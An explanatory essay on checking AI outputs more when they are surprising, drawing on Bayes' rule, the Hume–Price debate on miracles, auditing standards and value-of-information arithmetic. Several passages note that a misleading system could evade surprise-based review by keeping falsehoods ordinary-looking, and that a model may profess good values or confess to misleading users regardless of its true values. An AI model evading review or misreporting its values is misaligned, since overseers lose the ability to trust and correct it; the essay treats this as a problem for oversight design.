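# Checking AI outputs in proportion to how surprising they are

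## What it means to check an AI output more because it is surprising

Surprise-triggered checking means checking surprising AI outputs more often, or more deeply, than ordinary-looking ones. It is a policy for people who rely on AI systems and don't have time to verify every output. The habit is older than AI. Auditors look harder at figures that depart from their forecasts, and scientists rerun experiments that gave odd results. AI systems make the need for such a policy more pressing because they can produce text, code and proofs faster than people can read them.

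Suppose an investment firm uses a language model to summarise company accounts, and it has produced two summaries. In one, revenue rose 4% over the year, and in the other it tripled. A reviewer has one hour before both go to a client. Which summary should the reviewer spend that hour checking?

The further an AI output departs from what its readers expected, the more they should check it before relying on it, so the tripling should get more checking. *Checking* here means any work that helps to find out whether an output is correct or acceptable, such as opening the original filing, redoing a sum or ringing someone who knows the company.

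The argument for the rule is that few companies triple their revenue in a year, while an assistant can easily compare twelve months of sales with four by mistake. If a summary says revenue tripled, an error is a serious alternative explanation, which it isn't for growth of 4%. An hour of checking is therefore more likely to find an error when the summary reports a tripling.

The argument against is that the 4% may be wrong too. Perhaps revenue fell by 4% and the assistant lost a minus sign. Readers have no reason to look twice at such a figure, and if reviewers check a system only when its output surprises them, it can keep making that sort of mistake indefinitely. Worse, if the system or its operator has some reason to mislead readers, the system can escape every check by keeping its falsehoods close to what readers expect.

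Both arguments can hold at once. Suppose the assistant writes 1,000 summaries, and 20 of them surprise the reviewer. Half of the surprising summaries are wrong, and so are 3% of the other 980. Checking a surprising summary finds an error half the time, while checking an ordinary-looking one finds an error about one time in 33, so the reviewer's next hour is better spent on the surprising ones. But the surprising summaries contain only 10 errors, and the ordinary-looking ones contain about 29. Even if the assistant is merely careless, a reviewer who checks all the surprising summaries and no others catches only about a quarter of the errors.

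Financial auditing standards respond to both arguments. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for the audits of listed companies. Under its *AS 2305*, an auditor works out what a figure ought to be from prior years, budgets, industry margins or non-financial data such as square feet of selling space. The auditor also considers how large a gap to accept without further investigation, and must then evaluate significant unexpected differences. This follows the rule of checking surprising results more. Yet PCAOB adds that such comparisons alone are "not well suited to detecting fraud", because managers who can override the company's controls may have made adjustments that distort the relationships the auditor is comparing. PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 13* (2010), since replaced by *AS 2301*, told auditors to make their work less predictable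 by testing accounts that their own risk assessment would have passed over, picking items with unusually low amounts, or arriving unannounced. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is for reviewers to check randomly chosen outputs, whatever they look like.

Some ordinary AI users seem to have decided on their own to check surprising outputs more. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 and got 890 usable answers to an open question about whether, why and how they check. About 75% reported checking at least sometimes, and 11% volunteered that they check when a result looks suspicious or "absurd", or contradicts what they already know. Kelley and colleagues worry that users who wait for something suspicious may not check an output whose only errors are ones they cannot spot.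 In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, 38% of participants said they always verify, 51% selectively and 11% never. One described a more careful policy than checking on surprise alone, and reported being more likely to check when a wrong answer would do more damage, when their own knowledge was less help, and when the answer seemed more illogical. These are all self-reports, and what people actually check may differ.

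### The terms, and one calculation

*Surprise* is how far an output departs from the expectation set by a stated person, record or model. This source must be stated because expectations differ. For example, a tripling of revenue would surprise an outside reviewer but not a finance director whose company has just bought two competitors. The person, record or model used for the comparison is the *reference expectation*, and an output that departs little from it is *ordinary-looking*, whether or not it is correct.

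To get from surprise to doubt takes two more quantities. The *base rate* is how often claims of a given kind turn out to be true. The *likelihood ratio* is how probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Bayes' rule combines them, most simply in terms of odds (the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false):

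posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the evidence arrives, and here they come from the base rate. The posterior odds are the odds after the evidence is taken into account. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, as Simon Fraser University's *Bayes' theorem* explains.

The same calculation applies to the tripling, again with invented numbers. One company in a hundred in this line of business triples its revenue in a given year, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. The assistant reports a tripling for 80% of the companies whose revenue tripled and for 4% of those whose revenue did not. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 4, or 20. The posterior odds are 20 to 99, so the probability that revenue really tripled is 20/119, about 17%.

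Suppose 100 of 10,000 companies tripled their revenue. The assistant correctly reports 80 of those triplings, but also wrongly reports one at 396 of the other 9,900 companies. Of its 476 reported triplings, 80 are real.

A likelihood ratio of 20 is decent evidence, but it raises the claim's probability only from 1% to 17%, so the claim is still probably false. For the summary with 4% growth, if 30% of companies grow at about that rate, the same ratio raises the probability from 30% to about 90%. David Hume made this point about unusual testimony in 1748, without the numbers. A low base rate doesn't settle the matter alone, however, since a newspaper's report of a winning lottery number is believable even though that particular number was unlikely to win.

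A reviewer acting on that 17% can make two kinds of mistake. *False acceptance* means relying on an output that is wrong or harmful, and *false rejection* means discarding one that is correct and useful. Accepting all 476 reported triplings would produce 396 false acceptances, and rejecting them all would produce 80 false rejections. Which policy is worse depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and so does the acceptance threshold, the probability of correctness above which accepting is the better choice.

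In some work, false rejection is the main error to avoid. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) consider AI-generated solutions to hard research problems, where valid solutions are rare and losing one may mean losing a discovery. They define the false-rejection rate as the probability that a verifier rejects a solution, given that the solution is valid, and require it to stay below a fixed limit. They also point out that accuracy is a bad target here, because if 1% of the candidates are valid, a verifier that rejects everything is right 99% of the time without finding any valid solutions.

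### Doubting, checking and penalising

People who say that a surprising output "deserves scrutiny" may mean that readers should believe it less, that they should check it more, or that someone should rate the system lower because of it. These acts have different consequences, and a good argument for one is often a poor argument for another.

In the calculation above, the reader responds to the surprising output by believing it less. This takes no work, but it leaves the reader with a claim that has a 17% chance of being true, without knowing whether it is. If reviewers respond only with doubt, they will in practice discard surprising outputs, including the real triplings along with the false ones.

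Checking takes time and can settle the question. It usually goes along with doubt, but either can occur without the other. A reader may strongly doubt a claim and have no reason to check it, because no decision depends on it or because no likely result of the check would change what they do next. For example, a reader who saw millionfold revenue growth in a summary could refuse to send it to a client without first spending an hour on the accounts. Taken literally, then, the rule goes too far, because the most surprising outputs are sometimes so plainly wrong that checking them is a waste of time. A reader may also hardly doubt the 4% figure but check it anyway, because a bank is about to make a loan based on it.

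Penalising an output affects the system's future outputs. The developer lowers the system's reward in training, or the customer marks it down in an evaluation, but neither changes whether the claim about revenue is true. If a check has found an error, the penalty is for the error. But if surprise alone is enough, an assistant that correctly reports that revenue tripled would be marked down for it, and could avoid the penalty by understating the figure. Training on those marks could teach a system to make its outputs unsurprising even when the truth is surprising.

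Auditing rules separate these responses fairly well. When nobody can explain an unexpected difference, the PCAOB requires the auditor to consider that the risk of a misstatement may be higher and to perform further procedures to find out whether there is one. The auditor makes no finding against the company until those procedures are done.

In practice, checking is hard to separate from penalising, because checks cause delay and delay disadvantages whoever supplied the output. A vendor whose unusual results always wait a week for review has some reason to ship fewer of them, even if every one eventually passes.

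### Why reviewers cannot check everything

A reviewer with unlimited time would check both summaries and would not need the rule. The best recent figures on how short of time reviewers are come from software. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that each engineer gets merged. Compared with early 2025, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a human reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. Automated review made up for much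 of this decline, rising from about 19% of pull requests to about 84%.

This is a single company, and an unusually keen one. The code may not have got worse, since the share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. Reviewers could have dropped the checks that mattered least, or undone changes could be too crude a measure. He and colleagues caution that their measures miss defects, incidents and how easy the code is to maintain. The case does show that when output grew faster than reviewers could handle, people at this company checked a smaller share of it, and which share they checked depended on someone's decision or on habit.

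Better AI may not end the shortage. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) explains why with a simple model. In the model, a task consists of some number of separate decisions, and any meaningful check has to inspect at least a fixed fraction of them. A better system lowers that fraction, but for any given system, twice the output still means twice the checking. Liang acknowledges that this proportionality is more an assumption of the model than a discovery. It fails where a machine can do the checking, as with software tests or formal proofs, but it seems about right for the revenue summaries and for most writing that takes human judgement to assess.

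Total harm can grow even when accuracy improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a hypothetical agency that reviews applications. AI-assisted development triples the number of applications and better screening halves the agency's error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by half (3 × 0.5 = 1.5). The same work adds that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so the few errors in very accurate output may be harder to catch than the many in sloppy output.

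Where reviewers are looking for the rare good output, Nie and colleagues have a formula for the burden. Write *p* for the base rate of valid solutions, *r* for the share of invalid ones that an automatic filter rejects, and *f* for the filter's false-rejection rate. The number of solutions that experts must read for each valid one they receive is

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *f*))

If 1% of solutions are valid and there is no filter, experts must read 100 solutions for each valid one they find. A hypothetical filter that rejects 80% of the invalid solutions and 5% of the valid ones reduces that to about 22. At the same low false-rejection rate, the filter that Nie and colleagues built left an average of 46% fewer invalid solutions for human review than methods that poll a model repeatedly and count its votes. It proposes specific errors and tests whether each is real and serious. It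 does not explicitly consider how surprising a solution looks, so it is an alternative to using surprise to decide what experts should spend their time on.

Another alternative is to check outputs at random. This can catch errors that look ordinary, but it takes many checks when errors are rare. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) sampled claims at random from sets with known answers and found that a limited audit was least informative when a document was largely correct but contained a few hidden errors. The audit also became less informative as the document got longer. For example, suppose a reviewer checks 10 random claims in a report with 100 claims, 2 of which are false. The reviewer has about a 19% chance of checking at least one false claim. If the report has 200 claims and 2 are false, the chance is about 10%. These figures assume, as the experiments did, that the reviewer never misjudges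 a claim.

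## When a surprising report deserves more doubt

In the invented example of the company accounts, most reported triplings were false because so few companies triple their revenue. The Scottish philosopher David Hume reasoned similarly in "Of Miracles" (1748), arguing that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. If somebody told Hume that a dead man had come back to life, he would consider whether the speaker was lying or mistaken, or the man had really risen, and reject the less likely explanation. He also thought that testimony about merely odd events was weaker evidence the more unusual the event, and he recalled a Roman saying about stories too incredible to believe even from Cato.

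A reviewer could apply Hume's maxim to an AI output by comparing how often the system is wrong with how often claims like the one it made are true. This comparison gives the right answer for some outputs and a badly wrong one for others.

In *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, Millican describes a case where Hume's maxim works. One person in a million has a certain genetic condition, and a test for it is wrong one time in a thousand, whether or not the person has the condition. Fred tests positive. In a population of a billion, the test would correctly flag 999 of the 1,000 people who have the condition and wrongly flag 999,999 of the others, so Fred's chance of having it is only 1 in 1,002. Most people, in Millican's experience, conclude instead that Fred very probably has it. If Fred had followed Hume's maxim, he would have compared the test's error rate of one in a thousand with the condition's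 frequency of one in a million, and he would have been right to take comfort.

### Price's lottery

Richard Price, a Dissenting minister, replied to Hume in his *Four Dissertations* (1767). He had already arranged to publish a paper on probability by his late friend Thomas Bayes. Stigler (2013), in *The True Title of Bayes's Essay*, argues that Price wanted to use the paper against Hume. Price circulated copies under a bolder title, which described a method for calculating "the exact Probability of All Conclusions founded on Induction", and he used the same words in his reply to Hume's essay.

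Price objected that people rightly believe reports of very improbable events every day. *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles* (Earman, 1993) recounts one of his examples, a newspaper report that ticket 11,423 has won a lottery. Selling more tickets makes that result less probable but doesn't make readers doubt the newspaper more. If Hume were right, they ought to stop believing lottery results once the lottery got big enough.

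A made-up example shows why Price's readers are reasonable. Suppose the lottery has a million tickets and the newspaper names the wrong winner once in 10,000 reports. By Hume's maxim, nobody should believe a report that ticket 11,423 won, because a mistake is a hundred times more likely than that win. But in 10 billion such lotteries, ticket 11,423 would win 10,000 times, and the newspaper would correctly report 9,999 of those wins. It would also make about a million mistakes, but if they fell evenly on the losing tickets, only one would name ticket 11,423 as the winner. So 9,999 of the 10,000 reports that ticket 11,423 won would be true, which gives each report a 0.9999 probability of being true. That is the newspaper's usual accuracy, and it doesn't depend on the number of tickets.

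A yes-or-no report works differently. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a program reports whether each loan file contains a forged signature. One file in 1,000 does, and the program misjudges 2% of forged files and 2% of honest ones. Among 100,000 files, it flags 98 of the 100 forged ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 98 of its 2,096 flags, or about 4.7%, are correct.

The main reason for the gap is that the newspaper has many more ways of being wrong. A mistaken newspaper could name any of 999,999 wrong tickets, so it would hardly ever name ticket 11,423 by mistake, whereas a program that is mistaken about an honest file can only report a forgery. The newspaper also makes fewer mistakes than the program, but this matters less. A newspaper that named the wrong winner 2% of the time would still have a 98% chance of being right about ticket 11,423. The program's flag has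 a likelihood ratio of 49, meaning that it is 49 times as probable if the file contains a forgery as if it doesn't. For the original newspaper's report that ticket 11,423 won, the ratio is about 10 billion.

*A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016) explains that the error rate to use is the probability that a witness would make this particular claim falsely, not how often the witness is wrong in general. An event that is improbable only because it is described in detail calls for no extra doubt. If an assistant reports that a company's revenue was $48,316,207, that exact figure was very unlikely beforehand, but so was every other exact figure, and a random misreading would almost never produce it.

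All this assumes that mistakes are spread evenly, and often they aren't. In *Hume's Abject Failure*, Earman discusses a case from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace in which the witness to a draw has some interest in announcing one number rather than another, perhaps because of a side bet. Suppose half of the newspaper's mistakes named the editor's ticket. Over the 10 billion lotteries, that ticket would win 10,000 times, but about 500,000 false reports would say it had won. A report of the editor's win would then have only about a 2% chance of being true, even though the newspaper's overall accuracy would be unchanged.

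An AI system can favor particular wrong answers without any such motive. An assistant that confuses thousands with millions will produce figures exactly 1,000 times too large, and one that reads the wrong column may give last year's revenue as this year's. A reviewer who knows about these faults has good reason to doubt a figure that one of them would produce, even if it looks ordinary, as last year's revenue would.

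A single accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular output is right. Lydia and Timothy McGrew make a similar point about human testimony in *The Reliability of Witnesses and Testimony to the Miraculous*. They criticise a traditional formula, which they trace to Condorcet, that gives each witness one number for reliability. They argue that it pushes people into a false choice between extreme scepticism and too much trust, because it leaves out the circumstances in which the witness spoke. Similarly, if a customer knows only that an assistant is "98% accurate", the chance that a surprising output is right could be 98% or under 5%, depending on what the errors in the other 2% are like.

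However, Price drew too strong a conclusion from his lottery. He held that an event's improbability doesn't in itself make testimony about it less trustworthy, and that testimony is wrong only when witnesses deceive others or are mistaken. He thought that if a witness with no wish to deceive was right nine times in ten, any event the witness reported had a nine-in-ten chance of having happened. Earman disproves this with the example of an urn containing 999 black balls and one white one. Someone draws a ball, and an honest witness who mistakes the colour one time in ten says it was white. The probability that it was white is only 1 in 112. With one black ball and one white ball, it would be nine in ten, as Price expected. Adding black balls makes a white draw rarer, but the witness is still just as likely to mistake a black ball for a white one.

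### What the maxim means

Scholars still disagree about what Hume was claiming. Earman, who calls "Of Miracles" an abject failure, thinks the maxim compares two probabilities that both take the testimony into account. Write *M* for the miracle and *t* for the testimony that it happened. The maxim then requires that

P(*M* given *t*) > P(not-*M* given *t*)

The two probabilities add up to one, so the condition holds exactly when the first is above one half. On this reading, Hume's maxim is a tautology, because it means that testimony makes a miracle more likely than not only when it makes the miracle more likely than not.

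Millican replies that Hume was weighing two separate things. One is the rate *f* at which testimony of a given kind is false, judging by the number and character of the witnesses and the way they speak. The other is the probability *m* that the event would have if nobody had testified to it. If *f* is the same whatever the witness is reporting, the probability that the event happens and the witness truly reports it is *m*(1 − *f*), and the probability that it doesn't happen and the witness falsely reports it is *f*(1 − *m*). These expand to *m* − *mf* and *f* − *mf*, so a true report is more probable than a false one exactly when *f* is less than *m*. This means the testimony is probably true only if false testimony of that kind is rarer than the event, which is close to what Hume wrote.

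This rule is useful and gave Fred the right answer, but Millican accepts that it is sometimes wrong. His counterexample is the 1967 Grand National. The BBC reported that Foinavon, a 100-to-1 outsider, had won after a pile-up at the 23rd fence stopped all the leading horses. Even if one such report in 20 contained a mistake, a mistake would have been far more probable than Foinavon winning that way. Listeners were still right to believe the BBC, because if a favourite had won an uneventful race, a mistaken report would almost certainly not have described Foinavon winning after a pile-up.

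Millican therefore suggests repairing the maxim by comparing the event with the particular report. Testimony should not establish *M* unless

P(*t* given not-*M*) < P(*M*)

Foinavon's win and the lottery report meet this criterion. Fred's test doesn't, because only one person in a million has the condition, while one in a thousand people without it would test positive. Charles Babbage suggested the same comparison in 1838. Earman considers it less useful than his own reading because it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the miracle to be more likely than not. He is strictly right, but this matters little when *M* is rare, because the criterion is then very nearly necessary, and it is also sufficient if the witness would have been sure to report *M* had it happened.

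Millican seems to have the better case about what Hume meant, since Hume wrote of testimony "of such a kind" and weighed it "apart and in itself", but on this reading the maxim is false rather than trivial. The choice between the two readings matters less to a reviewer, because both scholars do the arithmetic the same way and would believe the same reports.

They also disagree about whether Hume left any room for testimony to change his mind. Earman reads him as giving a law of nature a probability of one once experience has always agreed with it. No witness could then establish an exception, since multiplying a probability of zero by any likelihood ratio still gives zero. Millican disputes this reading, citing a 1761 letter in which Hume allowed a stronger proof from experience to overcome a weaker one. Whatever Hume thought, a probability of zero would be a mistake. *A Bayesian baseline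 for belief in uncommon events* gives a standard calculation in which the chance that the next observation will be an exception, after *n* without one, is 1/(*n* + 2). After a million observations, that is still about one in a million. Hume discussed an Indian prince who refused to believe in frost because he had never seen water freeze. A reviewer who treats an unprecedented AI result as impossible reasons the same way, and will discard a real discovery along with the errors.

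### When a report counts against its source

A strange enough story may also make people trust the person who told it less. Robert Fogelin, a philosopher who defended Hume, argued that this is the right response to any report that is improbable enough, whatever makes it improbable. In his example, Henry tells his friends about one chance meeting after another with famous people. One such story is believable, but after a dozen nobody trusts anything he says.

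McGrew, in *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous*, found that Fogelin had misdiagnosed Henry's case. She supposed that each meeting had a 1% chance of having happened and that Henry had a 1% chance of being an extravagant liar. If either was true, there was an 80% chance that he would tell the story, and otherwise he never would. After his first story, both probabilities rise from 1% to just over 50%, so we can doubt the witness more and also believe the story more. Both rise because the story rules out what had been by far the most likely possibility, that Henry was honest and had met nobody.

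After the second story, the probability that Henry is a liar is about 99%, and the probability that each meeting happened falls back to about 2%. After the third, he is almost certainly a liar, and his stories should barely affect anyone's beliefs about whom he has met. The hypothesis that he lies gains so much because it explains every story, while each meeting would explain only one. Lying doesn't have that advantage when there is only one improbable story, so McGrew rejects Fogelin's inference from Henry to a lone witness of a miracle.

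An assistant might report in one morning that three unrelated companies tripled their revenue. A single fault in how it reads dates could explain all three reports, whereas three rare events must have happened separately for them all to be true. The reviewer would do better to look for a fault before calling the companies.

*Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* (McGrew, 2025) explains when an improbable report should lower a witness's credibility. If the event is improbable only because it is specific, like the winning number in a fair lottery, reporting it doesn't lower the witness's credibility. In other cases, the report may lower the witness's credibility and still give the story substantial support. Agreement from a second, independent witness can "give back" credibility that the first one lost.

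A surprising report can make its source less credible, and independent confirmation can restore much of that credibility. In an invented example, one company in a hundred triples its revenue, and a reviewer is 90% sure that a program for reading accounts is sound. If it is sound, it is always right. If it is faulty, it reports a tripling half the time, whatever the accounts contain. When the program reports that a company's revenue tripled, the probability that the program is sound drops from 90% to 15%, while the probability that revenue tripled rises from 1% to 16%. Then a second program, which the reviewer trusts equally and whose chance of being faulty is independent of the first's, reports a tripling at the same company. The probability of a tripling rises to 78%, and the probability that the first program is sound rises to 74%.

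When several independent witnesses agree, a less plausible report can even deserve more confidence than a more plausible one. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, call this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. Suppose a bad scan has smudged part of a growth figure, and two people each make out the smudged part half of the time and otherwise guess at random. If the smudge covers a plus or minus sign, and both signs are equally likely, one person's reading has a 75% chance of being right. If both people give the same sign, the chance rises to 90%. If the smudge covers two digits, with all hundred possibilities equally likely, one person's reading has only about a 50% chance of being right. But if both people give the same two digits, the chance is 99%, because two people guessing would rarely choose the same pair.

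These gains depend on the witnesses being independent. Millican adds that the person judging them has to know they are independent, which is hard to establish when followers of the same religion all report the same miracle. It is also hard to establish for AI systems that share training data. If the second program in the example were a copy of the first, with the same faults, its agreement would leave the probability of a tripling at 16%.

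### Surprise and rival explanations

Every lottery result is improbable, but only some of them surprise people. In *Probability and Evidence* (2016, first published in 1982), Paul Horwich considers what makes an event surprising. He points out that people can be surprised by something they had no beliefs about, such as the moon exploding, as well as by something they firmly believed would not happen. On his account, a surprising event is improbable given what people assume, and it would be more probable under some rival set of assumptions that isn't itself extremely improbable.

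Horwich compares someone who wins a lottery with a billion entrants to someone who wins three lotteries with a thousand entrants each. If the draws are fair, both outcomes have a probability of one in a billion, but only the triple win is surprising, because cheating would explain it. Cheating could also explain the single win, but before the draw there was no more reason to suspect cheating on behalf of that entrant than any other, so this explanation was itself extremely improbable.

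*Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016) describes a case where the rival explanation is more likely from the start. Donna wins the Georgia State Lottery with three tickets out of more than 10 million, and her husband John is the lottery's president. John protests that somebody had to win, and that a stranger would have had roughly the same small chance. He is right about the chances in a fair draw, but people have a reason to suspect him that they wouldn't have if a stranger had won. Suppose there was a one in a million chance that he would rig the draw for his wife. Her chance of winning fairly was about three in 10 million, so after her win it is about 77% likely that he rigged it.

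People who read about Donna's win should doubt that the draw was fair, but they have no new reason to doubt that she won. Surprising news about an AI system can also be accurate. If a model that had always done badly on a test suddenly gets a perfect score, the score may be real, and the most likely explanation may be that the answers were in its training data. Rechecking the marking would not reveal that.

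Harker (2012), in *A Surprise for Horwich (and Some Advocates of the Fine-Tuning Argument)*, agrees that an event has to be more than improbable to be surprising, but argues that Horwich's definition leaves out important features of surprise. He proposes another definition that he thinks fits people's intuitions better. He concludes from it that people who argue from how finely the universe seems to be tuned for life are not justified in attaching significance to the fact that this tuning surprises us.

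If Harker is right, a reviewer's surprise doesn't show that a good rival explanation exists. Even if Horwich's condition fails as a definition of surprise, it is still a useful test of when to doubt. A surprised reviewer can ask what fault would have made the output likely, and how common that fault is. If there is no plausible answer, the output may be surprising only because the reviewer knows little about the subject.

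### Extraordinary claims and ordinary ones

In one sense, extraordinary claims do need extraordinary evidence. For a claim to end up more likely than not, the likelihood ratio of the evidence has to be greater than the prior odds against the claim, so a claim with a prior probability of one in a million needs a ratio of about a million. Hume's admirers often say that the need for extraordinary evidence is the lesson of his maxim, but Earman dismisses this as a platitude that Hume's opponents already accepted.

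But evidence that strong can look ordinary. One line in a newspaper had a likelihood ratio of 10 billion in the lottery example. Weaker pieces of evidence can also combine into strong evidence. The assistant's report of a tripling had a ratio of 20, and five independent pieces of evidence that strong have a combined ratio of 3.2 million. People who take the slogan to mean that an unlikely claim needs dramatic proof, or an unusually distinguished source, will reject many true reports.

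Ordinary claims can also need more than ordinary evidence, though the slogan is easily misread to mean they don't. Evidence doesn't support a claim if it would have been the same were the claim false, as may well be the case when an AI system describes its own values. Suppose a developer asks a model whether it cares about being honest with users, and it says yes. A model that cares about honesty would give this unsurprising answer, but so would a model that had only learned in training which answer people wanted to hear.

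Some invented numbers show how little evidence a favourable report provides. Suppose 80% of models like this one have the values their developer intended and 20% don't. Models with the intended values give a favourable report 99% of the time, and the others do so 97% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 99 divided by 97, or about 1.02, so a favourable report raises the probability of good values from 80% to only 80.3%. The developer may still be fairly confident in the model, but almost all of that confidence was there before the report.

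Asking again doesn't help much either, because a model that has learned to give the favourable answer will probably give it every time. If the developer got 1,000 favourable answers and treated each as independent evidence, the combined likelihood ratio would be about 700 million, even though the repeated answers probably add little evidence beyond the first.

The same problem arises with a model's opinion of the rules it was trained on. Anthropic has published a constitution describing the values and conduct it wants from its Claude models. If training on such a document makes a model likely to endorse it whether or not it is good, the endorsement is weak evidence that the document is good. It is also weak evidence that the model will follow it.

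The developer may learn more from an unexpected admission. With the same invented numbers, suppose the remaining answers are all admissions that the model would mislead users to get its way. Models with the intended values make this admission 1% of the time and models with bad values 3% of the time, so it raises the probability of bad values from 20% to about 43%. That is a much bigger change than the favourable report produced, but only 14 models in 1,000 would make the admission, and 97% of the models with bad values would not.

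Even a ratio of three depends on how the developer asked. A question that invites the model to play a villain might get a confession from good and bad models equally often, and the confession would then provide no evidence. A different question might make the favourable answer more useful. Suppose models with bad values couldn't tell which answer the developer wanted and gave the favourable one only 60% of the time. Its likelihood ratio would then be 1.65, and it would raise the probability of good values from 80% to about 87%.

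## How much checking a surprising output is worth

A reviewer can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that an output is correct. Whether to accept the output, reject it or check it further also depends on how bad it would be to accept a wrong output or reject a correct one.

Suppose, with invented costs, that the investment firm loses $900 whenever it sends a client a wrong summary. It loses $100 whenever it throws a correct one away, because an analyst then has to write another. Call the probability that a summary is correct *p*. Over many such summaries, accepting them unchecked would lose the firm an average of 900(1 − *p*) dollars each, and rejecting them would lose it 100*p* dollars each. Accepting is cheaper when

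900(1 − *p*) < 100*p*

which is true when *p* is above 900/1,000, or 0.9. For any pair of costs, the acceptance threshold is

cost of false acceptance / (cost of false acceptance + cost of false rejection)

If both mistakes do the same damage, the threshold is one half. The firm's threshold is higher because a wrong summary does nine times as much damage as a lost one.

### What a check is worth

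Now suppose the reviewer can buy a perfect check, which always reveals whether a summary is correct. A reviewer who buys it makes no mistakes and loses only the price of the check. Without it, the reviewer would choose whichever of accepting and rejecting had the lower expected loss, so that lower loss is what the check saves:

value of a perfect check = the smaller of 900(1 − *p*) and 100*p*

This is a simple case of the value of information, which Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer analyzed in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Ronald Howard in "Information Value Theory" (1966). A check is worth something only if its result could change what the reviewer does. The table gives the firm's figures for a check that costs $20, also an invented number.

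| Probability that the summary is correct | Expected loss from accepting | Expected loss from rejecting | Value of a perfect check | Gain after paying $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $891 | $1 | $1 | −$19 |
| 17% | $747 | $17 | $17 | −$3 |
| 50% | $450 | $50 | $50 | $30 |
| 90% | $90 | $90 | $90 | $70 |
| 97% | $27 | $97 | $27 | $7 |
| 99% | $9 | $99 | $9 | −$11 |

The check pays for itself only if both expected losses are above $20. The loss from rejecting is above $20 when *p* is more than 0.2, and the loss from accepting is when *p* is less than about 0.978. The check is worth most at the threshold of 0.9, where the two expected losses are equal. It saves $90 there, so a check is never worth more than $90 to the firm.

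Of the reviewer's two original summaries, the one reporting that revenue tripled had about a 17% chance of being right, and the one reporting 4% growth had about a 90% chance. Checking the first would save the firm $17 and cost $20, while checking the second would save about $90. With these costs, the reviewer should discard the surprising summary without checking it and spend the time on the ordinary-looking one.

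The original argument for checking the tripling was that a check would be more likely to find an error. That is true, but finding an error doesn't help if the reviewer was going to discard the summary anyway. Surprise makes a check more valuable only while the output is still probable enough to accept. Below that threshold, each further fall in probability makes the check less valuable, and an output that is almost certainly wrong is better discarded without a check.

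The costs also matter for the batch of 1,000 summaries, in which half of the 20 surprising ones and 3% of the other 980 were wrong. Checking saves an average of $50 per surprising summary and $27 per ordinary-looking one. A reviewer with time for only 20 checks should use them all on the surprising summaries. But every check is worth more than its $20 price. After subtracting that price, the firm would gain $600 from checking the surprising summaries and $6,860 from checking the ordinary-looking ones, because there are so many more of them. The firm would do better to hire another reviewer than to refine its rule for choosing what to check.

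### When discarding is expensive

The advice to discard reverses when a false rejection would be very expensive. Suppose the firm would have invested in the company if its revenue had really tripled, and missing the opportunity would cost $100,000, with the other costs unchanged. The acceptance threshold falls to 900/100,900, or about 0.9%, and the $20 check is now worth its cost at any probability between one in 5,000 and 97.8%. For the tripling, which has a 17% chance of being right, the check is worth about $750. A less probable output now deserves more checking, until its probability falls below 0.9%. Wrongly rejecting a correct result is often a serious loss in research, which is why Nie and colleagues strictly limited how many valid solutions their filter could reject.

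If each mistake were a hundred times as bad as in the first example, the threshold would still be 0.9, because it depends only on how bad the two mistakes are relative to each other. But checking would be worthwhile at any probability between 0.2% and about 99.98%, so the reviewer should check even summaries that look ordinary and very probably are. An AI user deciding what to check may therefore learn more from asking how bad a mistake would be than from asking whether the output looks odd.

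A check can also give the reviewer the information needed to correct a wrong output, as when the company's filing shows the actual revenue. Suppose a corrected summary is worth $10 more to the firm than no summary. If a summary has a 17% chance of being right, checking it gains the firm, on average, $17 from keeping correct summaries and about $8 from correcting wrong ones, which together exceed the $20 cost of the check. If a correction were worth more than $20, even a summary that was certainly wrong would be worth checking.

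*Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) shows how much the value of checking depends on whether it repairs the answer. A small language model answered 1,319 school mathematics problems, then tested each answer in at least two ways and changed it only if a test failed. In 38 cases, the first attempt had run out of space before it was finished. Only 15.8% of those attempts had the right answer, and checking raised that to 52.6%. The other 1,281 attempts were already 95.7% correct, and checking them lowered the figure to 94.6% because the model changed some right answers to wrong ones. Dip and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to predict which attempts a check would repair. Checking only the 3% of problems it selected raised overall accuracy from 93.4% to 94.5%, while checking every problem left accuracy unchanged.

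The table assumes a perfect check, but those results show that a real one can make answers worse. On a set of common-sense questions, checking every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%. Such a check has negative value even before counting the effort it takes. The mathematics results also suggest giving the model more space for its first attempt as an alternative to checking. Doubling that space worked about as well as selective checking and used less computation in total.

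### Several checks on one output

Most checks fall somewhere between perfect and harmful. Suppose a check passes every correct summary and one in ten wrong ones. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 10, and a failure proves that the summary is wrong.

Two checks can be worth buying even when one alone isn't. Suppose, at the firm's original costs, that a summary has a 40% chance of being correct. If it passes a check, that chance rises to about 87%, still below the 90% threshold. The reviewer would reject the summary whether it passed or failed, so a single check is worth nothing. But the reviewer could plan to run a second check on any summary that passes the first. That plan costs $34.60 on average, with $29.20 going to checks and $5.40 to wrong summaries that pass both. Rejecting the summary without checking it would lose $40 on average.

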